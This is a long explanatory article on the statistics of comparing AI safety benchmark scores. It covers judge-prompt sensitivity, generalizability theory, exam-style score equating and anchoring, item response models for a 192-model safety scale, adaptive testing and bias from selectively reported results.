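Only the first four categories pass, but the margins in the first seven rows are at most 0.03 in either direction, which is very small with 13 models. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that the original method has no significance test and that its raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error. Campbell and Fiske themselves thought that tests of individual differences typically fail this criterion. The criterion is especially hard to pass here because an abliterated model will look unsafe in every category, which raises the values in the second column.

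The last three rows are different, with gaps of 0.33 to 0.40. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since privacy rankings agree fairly well with other rankings from the same benchmark. The researchers found that the prompts the scorers disagreed on most included requests such as how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise an answer only if it gives usable steps. The researchers also matched categories by name, so two "privacy" sets may contain quite different requests. A claim that one model is safer than another on privacy therefore means little unless it names the benchmark.

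### Rewording the judge's instructions

Khan and Hadfield-Menell exchanged whole scorers, so their results don't show whether the judge model, the rubric or something else made the difference. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used the same judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and definition of harm throughout and varied only the instructions. The judge graded six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench under 12 versions of its prompt. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

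Some versions had the judge assess a response claim by claim, and others had it assess the response as a whole. Some gave the judge an expert persona. These choices had less effect than rewording alone, which moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. The rate was 20.3% with a version that opened with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with one that opened with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

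The swing was far from equal across models. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%, so its lead over DeepSeek was about 10 points under one version and 32 under another. Converting to log-odds doesn't fix this, as the lead still grows from 1.5 logits to 2.4. DeepSeek was nearly always the least safe model, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet often changed places. When Zhang resampled the requests, different wordings put these two in opposite orders in 84% of the samples. (Sonnet was also grading its own responses.)

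Most of the instability came from copyright requests. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their average harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, which would alone move the six models' overall average by about 10 points. That average moved by 12. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't move at all. The experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is most accurate. Each model also gave only one response per request.

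Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed three judges on 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, wording for less than 0.5%, and the combination of wording and judge for a further 12.4%. The small share for wording need not contradict Zhang's result. A rewording that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient, and the average over judges then barely changes. Zhang's main experiment had only one judge, so the effects of a rewording could not cancel across judges.

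### Dividing up the variance

Messing's percentages come from *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. It treats a score as one draw from many that a tester would have accepted equally well, with other questions, other raters or another day, and estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation. For models tested on several benchmarks, the simplest version is

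score = average + model + benchmark + (model × benchmark) + remainder

The benchmark term is how hard the benchmark is for all models. The *interaction*, model × benchmark, is how much better or worse a model does on a particular benchmark than its general standing predicts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory, separates effects that shift all scores from those that change their order. A hard benchmark lowers every model's score without changing the order of the models, but an interaction can reverse that order.

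In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied the theory to tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Gringras tested six commercial and open models directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that makes several calls to a model to produce one answer. Most of the variation between single responses came from differences within each test, and the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for only 1.9%. In the analysis of average rates, which leaderboards rank, this interaction accounted for 58.8% of the random variance.

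The theory summarises the consequences in a coefficient, G, which runs from 0 (the ranking would not carry over to other benchmarks of the same sort) to 1 (it would carry over perfectly). If the interaction is the main source of error, then for an average over n benchmarks

G ≈ V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)

where V is a variance. Gringras estimated G at 0.251 for the four benchmarks. By this formula, the interaction variance is about 12 times the variance between models. In percentage points, the models' general standings have a standard deviation of about 2.6, and each model's departures from its standing have one of about 9. Twelve benchmarks would raise G to about 0.5, and it would take nearly 50 to reach 0.8.

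Adding prompts from the same four benchmarks would hardly help, because a model that is unusually good at one benchmark would also do unusually well on new prompts from it. An overall safety ranking would then mostly reflect which benchmarks its designers chose to average. The estimate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on five models (one of the six lacked valid data for a benchmark) and its 95% interval is 0 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the result as near-zero generalizability, which is within that interval but is a stronger claim than the current estimate supports.

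The same reasoning applies to judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a judge favours one model's style, only adding judges reduces the error, however many test items are used. Real differences between models can still outweigh such effects. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the model under test explained more of the variation in safety scores than either the judge or the auditor, even among models that differed only in size.

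### What has to be held fixed

For the prompts to be the only difference between two models' tests, both tests must use the same scorer, including the judge model and its version, the exact wording of its instructions, the rubric, the scale and the threshold. The number of attempts per prompt, the sampling settings and the definition of each category of harm must also match.

The answer format and any scaffold also change the results. When Gringras turned multiple-choice sycophancy questions into open-ended ones, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 34% to 53%, and the top model changed from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the models may not have behaved differently. With one scaffold, which splits a question into parts, Opus did 17 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 did 19 points better.

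A shared scorer can make more mistakes on one model than on the other. It can also be stricter about one set of prompts than another, as HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's scorers seem to be. Testers can check for this by having people label some responses from both sets, or by using several scorers and seeing whether the models rank in the same order with each.

Regrading both models' saved responses with one scorer removes the difference in scorers, but it can't reveal whether one model had the harder prompts.

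## School examinations with different question papers

Examination boards write a new paper for each sitting, because candidates who had already seen the questions would have an advantage. The papers follow the same specification, but one is usually a little harder than another. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-question test on which the average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The second year's candidates may have been better, or their paper may have been easier, and the two averages alone aren't enough to tell which. The same problem arises when two models are tested on different scenarios, because a difference in their safety rates may come from the models or from the scenarios.

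Converting the scores so that every sitting has an average of 50 would be a flawed solution. Kolen points out that candidates would gain by sitting the test alongside weaker ones. If August's candidates are generally stronger than February's, anyone who knows this should choose February. The conversion would also hide any change in standards, since the average would always be 50. A safety score that only ranked a model against others released in the same few months would have both faults.

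Boards instead use *equating*, which converts scores on one paper to the scale of another so that the scores are interchangeable. Suppose Form 2 is one point easier than Form 1, and Form 3 is one point easier than Form 2. A score of 30 on Form 3 is then worth 29 on Form 2 and 28 on Form 1, and a board would report the same result for all three. A board can maintain a scale for years by linking each new form to an earlier one, although each link adds some error.

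### Separating the paper from the candidates

The most direct way to find out which of two papers is harder is to give both to the same candidates. This doubles the testing time, and candidates may do worse on the second paper because they are tired or better because they have had practice. Boards can balance these effects by having half the candidates take the papers in the opposite order.

A board can instead hand out the two papers alternately, so that each candidate takes only one. If the two groups are large, their average ability is nearly the same, so a difference between their average scores reflects a difference in difficulty. This method requires more candidates, and both papers must be used at the same sitting, which can be a security problem. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) notes that it is harder to guarantee that the groups are equivalent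 when the sittings are at different times.

Many boards therefore accept that the groups are unequal and measure the difference. Group P sits paper X, group Q sits paper Y, and both groups answer a common set of anchor questions. Specialists call this the *nonequivalent groups with anchor test* design. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) reports that the SAT, an American college admissions test, first used it in 1941. The anchor questions may count towards each candidate's score or form a separate section that doesn't.

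### Chained linear equating

Suppose the two groups have these results:

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Paper taken | X | Y |
| Average on the paper | 70 | 72 |
| Standard deviation on the paper | 10 | 10 |
| Average on the anchor | 14 | 16 |
| Standard deviation on the anchor | 4 | 4 |

Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations above or below the average. The chained version does this twice. It converts a score on X to an anchor score using group P, who took both, and then converts the anchor score to a score on Y using group Q:

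a = 14 + (4/10)(x − 70)

y = 72 + (10/4)(a − 16)

A score of 70 on X is P's average, so it corresponds to 14, P's average on the anchor. In group Q, 14 is half a standard deviation below the anchor average, so it corresponds to 67 on Y, which is half a standard deviation below Q's average on Y. Substituting one equation into the other gives y = x − 3 for every score.

Group Q beat group P by half a standard deviation on the anchor, which is worth 5 points on a paper. If the two papers had been equally hard, Q should have scored 5 points higher than P. It scored only 2 points higher, so paper Y, which Q took, was 3 points harder.

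This calculation assumes that each conversion would also hold in the other group. The board can't check this directly, because nobody in P took Y and nobody in Q took X. Other methods make different assumptions and give different answers. One uses regression in group Q to predict P's average on Y from P's anchor scores. If the correlation between anchor and paper scores is r, the predicted average is 72 − 5r. With r = 0.8 this is 68, so Y looks only 2 points harder than X. With r below 0.4, X would look harder.

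The regression estimate is closer to the raw scores because regression attributes part of a low anchor score to bad luck. That is sensible for one candidate, but luck mostly averages out over a large group. Levine's method corrects for luck in the other direction, by using only the spread that comes from real differences between candidates. If those differences account for 90% of the variance on the papers and 70% on the anchor, a 70 on X is equivalent to about 66.3 on Y.

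The methods agree when the two groups have the same distribution of anchor scores, or when anchor and paper scores correlate perfectly. According to Moses's summary of the research, regression-type methods have smaller standard errors and do better when the groups are similar, while chained methods are less biased when the groups differ more. *The Missing Data Assumptions of the Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test (NEAT)* (Sinharay and Holland, 2009) compared three methods on datasets that each satisfied the assumptions of only one method, and found chained equating somewhat more satisfactory overall. In this example, the choice of method changes the adjustment by less than 2 points. With a bigger difference between the groups or a weaker anchor, its effect could easily be larger than the difference in difficulty that the board wants to remove.

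### Choosing the anchor questions

Equating with unequal groups depends on a strong assumption, which the *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to some equating software, states plainly: the anchor accounts for all the difference in ability between the groups. This is most plausible when the anchor is a small copy of the whole test. Kolen shows what can go wrong with a test made up equally of two types of question:

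| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on Type I questions | 70% | 80% |
| Correct on Type II questions | 80% | 70% |
| Correct on the whole test, half of each type | 75% | 75% |
| Correct on an anchor with three quarters Type I | 72.5% | 77.5% |

The groups are equally good on the whole test, but B looks 5 points better on the anchor. A board that trusted this anchor would conclude that B's paper had been harder and would raise B's scores without good reason. The same error could occur if two AI developers shared a set of scenarios that were mostly about fraud, while their full tests gave equal weight to fraud and cybercrime. The model that handled fraud better would look safer overall.

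Moses repeats long-standing advice that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or a fifth of the number on the test. Longer anchors are more reliable and can cover the content better. An anchor's average difficulty should be close to the full test's, but its spread of difficulty need not match. Boards also try to put shared questions in similar positions on both papers, because a question can be harder at the end of a paper than at the beginning. If the anchor is a separate section, candidates shouldn't be able to recognise it, because they might not try as hard on questions that don't count. Kolen suggests linking a new paper to two earlier ones through separate anchors, so the board can check whether the two conversions agree.

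AI developers could use anchors without giving up their private tests if each ran its own scenarios plus a common set. It would be hard to keep the common set out of training data for long enough to be useful. If one model had trained on the anchors, it would look safer than it was, and its developer's private test would look harder than it was.

### Requirements for equating

If two tests are too different, even a good anchor can't make their scores interchangeable. Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, collected the usual requirements for interchangeable scores from earlier work, and Moses lists them with some later additions. The last column of the table shows how they apply to safety tests.

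| Requirement | Meaning | How two safety tests could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same thing | One measures refusal and the other lying |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing and scoring match | The tests use different judges |
| Equal and high reliability | Both scores are equally precise, and precise enough | One has 20 scenarios and the other 200 |
| Equity | No test-taker has a reason to prefer either test | A borderline model has a better chance of passing one of them |
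| Invariance across groups | The conversion is the same whichever group supplies the data | A conversion worked out on older models fails for newer ones |
| Symmetry | Converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original | Someone uses a prediction of Y from X as the conversion |

Ordinary regression can't be used to convert scores between papers because the conversion must be symmetric, and regression isn't. Suppose the same candidates take both papers, with averages of 70 on X and 67 on Y, a standard deviation of 10 on each, and a correlation of 0.8. Regression predicts that someone with 80 on X will get 75 on Y, but that someone with 75 on Y will get 76.4 on X, not 80. Linear equating converts 80 on X to 77 on Y, and 77 on Y back to 80 on X.

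Equity is much harder to achieve. Frederic Lord, who introduced the idea, wanted no candidate to have a reason to prefer one paper over the other. Brennan (2022) explains that, for candidates at any given true level, this requires the whole distribution of scores on one paper to match the distribution of converted scores on the other, not just their averages.

Two tests of equal difficulty can give a model very different chances of passing if one is longer. If a regulator requires 95% safe responses and a model's true rate is 90%, the model has about a 39% chance of passing a test of 20 scenarios, where it needs at least 19 safe responses. On 200 similar scenarios, it needs at least 190, and its chance of passing is about 1%. The developer would therefore much prefer the shorter test. Converting the scores can't remove this difference, because chance affects the result more on a shorter test.

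Lord concluded that equating in his sense is possible only if both tests are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel, and strictly parallel tests don't need equating. *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* identifies an incorrect statistical assumption in his proof but shows that the theorem still holds, because test scores are discrete. It also shows that under a relaxed version of the problem, any two tests of the same ability can be equated, even if they differ in length and reliability. Moses treats the requirements as aspirations that real tests rarely meet in full. They are still useful for judging how far to trust a converted score.

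### Weaker links between tests

Equating corrects for unintended differences in difficulty between tests that were meant to be the same, but not for differences in content. Holland's *A Framework and History for Score Linking* distinguishes equating from prediction and from *scale aligning*, which puts different tests on a common scale.

Prediction is appropriate when someone wants to forecast a result. For example, students take the PSAT a year or so before the SAT, and a PSAT score gives a range of likely SAT scores. But the forecast works best for students like those whose results were used to develop it, and it doesn't make the two scores interchangeable.

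The SAT's verbal and mathematical scores are an example of scale aligning. The test's designers gave both sections the same distribution of scores among a reference group of students tested in 1990. A student whose mathematical score is higher than their verbal score ranks higher in mathematics than in the verbal section, relative to that group. The shared scale does not make the mathematical score a measure of how well the student reads.

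Researchers could align a refusal test and a cheating test in the same way, by running a fixed group of models on both and reporting how a new model ranks against that group on each. They could then say that a model is among the best at refusing harmful requests but only average at avoiding shortcuts. They couldn't convert its refusal rate into a cheating rate, or call one model safer than another by comparing the first model's refusal with the second's honesty.

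### Linking through question difficulties

Boards that use item response models can link papers through the difficulties of individual questions. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty, θ − b. A board that analyses each paper separately usually sets the average difficulty on each to zero. The two scales then have different zero points, as Celsius and Kelvin do, because of this convention and not because of the candidates or the questions.

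A shared question shows how far apart the zeros are. *Linking and Equating* (2014) sets out the calculation. If a question has an estimated difficulty of d_X in the analysis of paper X and d_Y in the analysis of paper Y, the shift is

t = d_X − d_Y

Adding t to the question's difficulty on the Y scale gives d_Y + (d_X − d_Y) = d_X. The board then adds the same t to every other difficulty and every ability on the Y scale.

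With several anchors, the board can average the shifts. Suppose three shared questions have difficulties of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 on the X scale, and −1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 on the Y scale. The shifts are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.7. A candidate at 1.0 on the Y scale is therefore at 1.7 on the X scale, and paper Y is 0.7 logits harder on average. If the model is right, the shifts should differ only by chance. Boards therefore look for anchors whose shifts differ markedly from the rest, and may drop them because such a question may be unusually hard for one group.

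Some item response models also let questions differ in how sharply they distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Linking then has to match the units of the two scales as well as their zeros. The board can avoid a separate linking step by analysing both papers together and estimating a single difficulty for each anchor. Either way, it needs enough candidates on each paper to estimate the difficulties.

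### Two models instead of thousands of candidates

Comparing two AI models undermines chained equating because there are only two test-takers. The standard deviations of 10 and 4 in the example measure how much candidates differ from one another, and a single model has no such spread.

A tester could run each model many times and use the spread between runs, but that spread measures chance variation rather than differences in the propensity to respond safely. Take an anchor of 20 scenarios and a test of 100 similar ones. If a model's propensity to respond safely rises by 10 percentage points, it gives 2 more safe responses on the anchor and 10 more on the test, so each anchor point should convert to 5 test points. Chance variation between runs grows only with the square root of the number of scenarios, so its standard deviation is about 2.2 times as large on the test as on the anchor, and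 chained equating would convert each anchor point to only about 2.2 test points.

The usual advice on anchor length also assumes many candidates. With 5,000 candidates in each group and a correlation of 0.8 between anchor and paper, the 3-point adjustment in the earlier example would have a standard error of only about 0.13 points. An anchor of 20 questions is long enough in that case because the board averages over 10,000 people, whereas two models that each respond once to 20 scenarios give only 40 responses.

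The Rasch model can still compare two models on shared scenarios, and it doesn't need to know how difficult those scenarios are. Consider a scenario of difficulty b on which exactly one of the two models responds safely. The odds that A responds safely are e^(θ_A − b), and for B they are e^(θ_B − b). The probability that A was the safe one is

e^(θ_A − b) / (e^(θ_A − b) + e^(θ_B − b)) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

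Scenario difficulty cancels out, so if only A was safe in n₁ scenarios and only B was safe in n₂, ln(n₁/n₂) estimates the gap θ_A − θ_B. Scenarios where both models were safe, or both unsafe, don't affect this estimate.

A scenario given to only one model can't affect the comparison between models, because there is no second response to compare. It adds one observation but also one more unknown, the scenario's difficulty.

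For a worked example, suppose A and B share 40 equally hard scenarios and respond once to each. A is safe in 80% of them and B in 65%. In log-odds these are 1.39 and 0.62, a gap of 0.77 logits in A's favour. Since the scenarios are equally hard, the standard error is

√[1/(40 × 0.80 × 0.20) + 1/(40 × 0.65 × 0.35)] ≈ 0.52

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 1.78, so the data are compatible with B being slightly safer.

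Now suppose that A's developer runs 1,000 more scenarios on A alone, and B's developer runs 1,000 different ones on B alone. A is safe in 90% of its extra scenarios and B in 50%. If the difficulties are otherwise unknown, the gap is still 0.77 and the standard error is still 0.52, because A's extra scenarios may simply have been easier. Reporting "1,040 scenarios per model" would be misleading, since only the original 40 affect the comparison.

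With the same two rates, about 70 shared scenarios would be enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero. If both models had been tested on all the extra scenarios, and these were about as hard as the original 40, the models would have 2,040 scenarios in common and the standard error would be about 0.07.

Unlike a student, a model without memory between runs doesn't get tired or learn from the first test, so testers can give both tests to both models. Anyone with access to both models and both sets of scenarios should do this rather than rely on an anchor. Anchors are for cases where the scenarios are private or a developer has withdrawn one of the models.

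Repeated runs also take little effort. Ten independent attempts at each of the 40 shared scenarios would reduce the standard error to about 0.16 if the Rasch model held exactly. But the extra attempts wouldn't show how the models compare on other scenarios. If A happens to be unusually good at several of those 40, it will probably be good at them every time.

### Adding other models or drawing scenarios at random

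Unshared scenarios become useful once a tester knows something about their difficulty. One way to learn it is to run a third model on both sets. In this example, A and B have no scenarios in common, and for simplicity the scenarios within each set are equally hard:

| | A's scenarios | B's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% safe | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 80% safe |
| Model C | 70% safe | 85% safe |

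A and B have the same raw rate, but C scored lower on A's scenarios than on B's. A is ahead of C by 0.54 logits on A's set, and C is ahead of B by 0.35 logits on B's set, so A is ahead of B by 0.89 logits. This resembles chained equating, except that a common test-taker, C, links the two tests instead of a common set of questions.

The standard error of the 0.89-logit gap now depends on the number of scenarios. It is about 0.50 with 100 scenarios in each set and one response to each, and falls to 0.16 with 1,000 in each set.

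The calculation assumes that A's scenarios are harder than B's by the same amount for all three models. If C had trained on some of B's scenarios, its 85% would make that set look too easy, and B would look less safe than it is. Using a reference panel of several models makes the comparison depend less on any one of them, but errors in the panel's difficulty estimates still affect the result. If the panel's estimate of the average difference in difficulty between the two sets has a standard error of 0.1 logits, the comparison of A and B can't be more precise than that, even with a million responses from each.

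The panel is unnecessary if scenarios are allocated at random. Suppose 500 scenarios are drawn at random from a pool for A, and a different 500 from the same pool for B. If A behaves safely in 80% of its scenarios and B in 65%, the difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 2.8, which is strong evidence that A is safer on that pool. If the developers had chosen their own sets, the same percentages would not show whether A is safer.

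The American army used this principle in the First World War for the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for recruits. According to Moses, its designers assigned questions to the different forms at random, partly to prevent cheating and partly to make the forms about equally difficult. They then checked the difficulties, kept only the forms that passed, and treated raw scores on those forms as interchangeable. Modern boards more often randomise which candidates get which paper. That doesn't help with only two models, but testers may have thousands of scenarios to allocate at random. They have to do so before seeing the responses, because a developer who could replace a few unfavourable scenarios after a trial run would again be choosing its own test.

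## One safety scale for 192 language models

A reference panel can link two models that were tested on entirely different scenarios. In August 2026 Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, working with researchers at UK AISI, published results from the largest panel yet run on safety tests. It includes 192 chat models, from small open ones to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The 5,255 scenarios came from eight public benchmarks, and 169 of the models completed all eight. Each benchmark's own judge scored the responses.

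The researchers say that a model's estimated safety "remains on a common scale when different models answer different subsets of items". If so, two developers could run different scenarios and still compare their results. The claim is right under certain conditions, which developers' published scores may well not meet.

### How sharply a scenario separates models

The Rasch model describes a scenario by its difficulty alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the two-parameter model, which adds a second number, a:

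P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

This number, a, is the scenario's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of a safe response rises as models get safer. For example, in a scenario with difficulty 0 and a = 0.5, a model at θ = −1 responds safely 38% of the time and a model at θ = 1 does so 62% of the time. With a = 2, those rates become 12% and 88%.

On a shared scenario, the log-odds gap between two models is now a(θ_A − θ_B). Difficulty still cancels but the discrimination, a, does not, so a tester needs to know a to convert the gap into a difference in safety. In the invented example of mild and strong scenarios, A led B by 0.75 logits on the mild ones and 0.41 on the strong ones. Under the Rasch model these leads can differ only by chance, but under the two-parameter model they could also differ because mild scenarios discriminate nearly twice as sharply as strong ones.

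Discrimination also affects how much each response counts. When models answer the same scenarios, their ranking depends on the total discrimination of the scenarios they handled safely, so a model that is safe only in one scenario with a = 2 ranks above one that is safe only in two scenarios with a = 0.5 each. This weighting makes statistical sense, but discrimination measures how well a scenario separates safer models from less safe ones, not how much harm an unsafe response would do, so a scenario about petty fraud can count more than one about a nerve agent.

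Within every benchmark, the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, was better for the equal-discrimination model on seven of them. The researchers had only about 170 models to estimate between 200 and 1,300 discriminations per benchmark. It is quite possible that discriminations differ but the data are too limited to estimate by how much.

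Having little data can also make the fitting unstable. If a scenario happens to split the models perfectly into a safer and a less safe group, the best-fitting value of *a* is infinite. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ran a standard software package on six large capability benchmarks in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, and it failed to reach a solution on four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with the instability by adding *priors*, assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards more ordinary ones.

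To check the effect of the priors, they split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench scenarios in one half kept 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half without priors, and 68% with them. For HarmBench, the figure rose from 38% to 76%. The estimates for single scenarios are still rough, so the better evidence for the method is how well it predicts the results of models left out of the fitting.

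### Tests of about ten scenarios

A response tells a tester most when the outcome was uncertain. In the two-parameter model, the information that a scenario gives about a model is

a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of responding safely. With a = 1, a scenario that the model handles safely half the time gives 0.25 units of information, and one that it handles safely 95% of the time gives less than 0.05. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information.

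*Adaptive testing* uses this formula to choose scenarios for each model. The program starts with a guess at θ, gives the most informative scenario for that value, updates the guess after the response, and repeats. Safer models soon get harder scenarios. Because the program chooses scenarios with uncertain outcomes, every model's share of safe responses moves towards half if the scenarios are varied enough. Raw percentages from two adaptive tests are therefore almost useless for comparing models, and any comparison has to rely on the scenarios' difficulties.

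Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the difficulties and discriminations from three quarters of the models, tested the rest adaptively, and repeated this for 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the ranking of the held-out models after about ten scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full benchmark's ranking. The error in the predicted scores was 18% to 34% lower than with ten scenarios drawn at random.

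The advantage of adaptive selection over random draws shrinks quickly as the number of scenarios grows. It was 4% to 21% at 25 scenarios, but by 50 scenarios random subsets predicted the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. For an average over all eight, random subsets needed about 55 scenarios to match the accuracy of 25 adaptive ones.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran a similar study on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models. They looked for the smallest adaptive test whose ranking of ten held-out models correlated at 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

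| Benchmark | Scenarios in full | Adaptive scenarios needed | Correlation with as many random scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Random selection did as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 scenarios. Part of the reason may be that only 29 models were tested on SafetyBench, which left 19 for estimating the properties of more than 11,000 questions. A tester who can run several hundred scenarios per model often gains little from adaptive selection.

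### What the common scale depends on

The adaptive tests are good evidence for a common scale. Held-out models answered different scenarios, and their estimates still put them in nearly the right order. But this evidence comes only from favourable conditions.

One condition is that the difficulties, which were estimated from other models, also hold for the new one. The splits were random, and 36 of the 192 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so a held-out model often had close relatives among the models used to estimate the difficulties. Models released next year may not have such relatives. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a scenario's estimated properties are specific to the models tested on it. A new model may also be safer than every model in the panel. If it responds safely to every scenario, the data show only that its θ is high. Wang and colleagues generate new scenarios for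 such models.

The scenarios must also all measure the same trait. Suppose a model's θ is 2 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for telling the truth, and all scenarios have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If four fifths of the scenarios test refusal and the rest test truthfulness, the model would respond safely 80% of the time, for an estimated θ of 1.4. If the proportions were reversed, it would respond safely 58% of the time, for an estimated θ of 0.3. The estimates differ by more than a logit although the model is the same, and knowing every scenario's difficulty doesn't correct for this.

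Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting each benchmark separately, so they have eight scales rather than one. On each scale, a θ of 1 means roughly one standard deviation above the panel's average. Models tested on different HarmBench scenarios can be compared on the HarmBench scale, but HarmBench and TruthfulQA scores are no more interchangeable than SAT verbal and math scores.

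### Why the missing responses are missing

The last condition concerns the scenarios that a model did not answer. The fitting procedure multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed responses and leaves out the missing ones. Whether this is justified depends on why they are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases.

Responses are *missing completely at random* if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the model or the scenario. This happens, for example, when a tester randomly picks 500 scenarios for each model. The missing responses make the estimates less precise but don't bias them.

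Responses are *missing at random* if the reason they are missing depends only on things that the tester has recorded and the analysis takes into account. In adaptive testing, for example, the program withholds easy scenarios from a model because of its earlier safe responses, which are in the data. Raw percentages are then misleading, but the two-parameter model can still give sound estimates.

Responses are *missing not at random* if the reason they are missing depends on the unseen responses. This happens when a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the system card. Suppose six test suites are equally hard, and a model misbehaves in 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% of the scenarios in them. Its overall rate is 22.5%, which gives a safety estimate of 1.24 logits on the Rasch scale. If the developer publishes only the best three suites, the rate falls to 15% and the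 estimate rises to 1.73. An item response model can't correct this, because it adjusts for differences in difficulty and these suites are equally hard. It could have corrected for the omission if the developer had instead skipped three suites that were known to be hard for every model.

Responses that a judge fails to score can create the same problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues left 35 of the 169 complete models out of their analysis of safety traits because a judge had failed to score at least one response from each. If judges fail more often on very harmful responses, these exclusions would tend to remove the less safe models.

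Public scores have far more gaps than this. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, mostly of capability, as of May 2026. Only 4,493 of the 59,408 model-benchmark pairs (7.6%) had a score. These scores cluster, with popular models tested on popular benchmarks, and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones. If the scores were scattered at random, two models would share fewer than two benchmarks on average. In a filtered version of the dataset, about four in five scores came from materials published by model developers, who choose which results to include.

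The table shows that reporting is selective, but not whether the missing scores are worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a method that fills in the gaps, and when they hid published scores from it, its predictions had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Because that check used only published scores, it can't show how well the method would predict results that developers chose to withhold. For a safety comparison, a list of tests that the developer committed to before running them would be more useful than a better way of filling gaps.

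### Adding new tests without moving old scores

Safety benchmarks become less useful over time, so a lasting scale has to take in new scenarios. The obvious method, refitting everything whenever a scenario is added, also shifts the estimates for old models. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same 200 test-takers answered the same questions as part of stronger and stronger groups. Refitting the questions each time moved the test-takers' estimates by up to 71% of the spread between test-takers, although their ability had not changed.

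*Fixed-parameter calibration* prevents this by freezing the estimated properties of the old scenarios. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) brought the method from educational testing to language models. The researchers fit an item response model to the first benchmark using a group of reference models, and choose representative questions as anchors. The reference models then answer a second benchmark, and the researchers estimate the properties of its questions while holding those of the old anchors constant. They choose anchors from the second benchmark and freeze their properties too. A new model answers only the anchors, and the old models don't have to be rerun.

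With 100 anchors per benchmark, the method predicted the full scores of about 400 models to within two or three percentage points. Random questions often ranked models nearly as well. On a suite of six benchmarks, 100 anchors gave a rank correlation of 0.94 and 100 random questions gave 0.91. On the subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 50 random questions did slightly better than 50 anchors. The method also needs many reference models, since results on the six-benchmark suite were unstable with 25 and became reliable at around 100.

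All of these benchmarks except TruthfulQA measure capability. On safety tests, the anchors' frozen difficulties would become too high for new models as developers trained them to refuse known prompts. Like examination boards, testers would need to check regularly whether each anchor still behaves like the others.

### How many kinds of safety there are

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the eight estimates for each model to check whether the benchmarks measure the same thing. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying traits that would explain why scores rise and fall together. They chose three factors, which explained 77% of the variance between models, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one.

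| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching strings of text |

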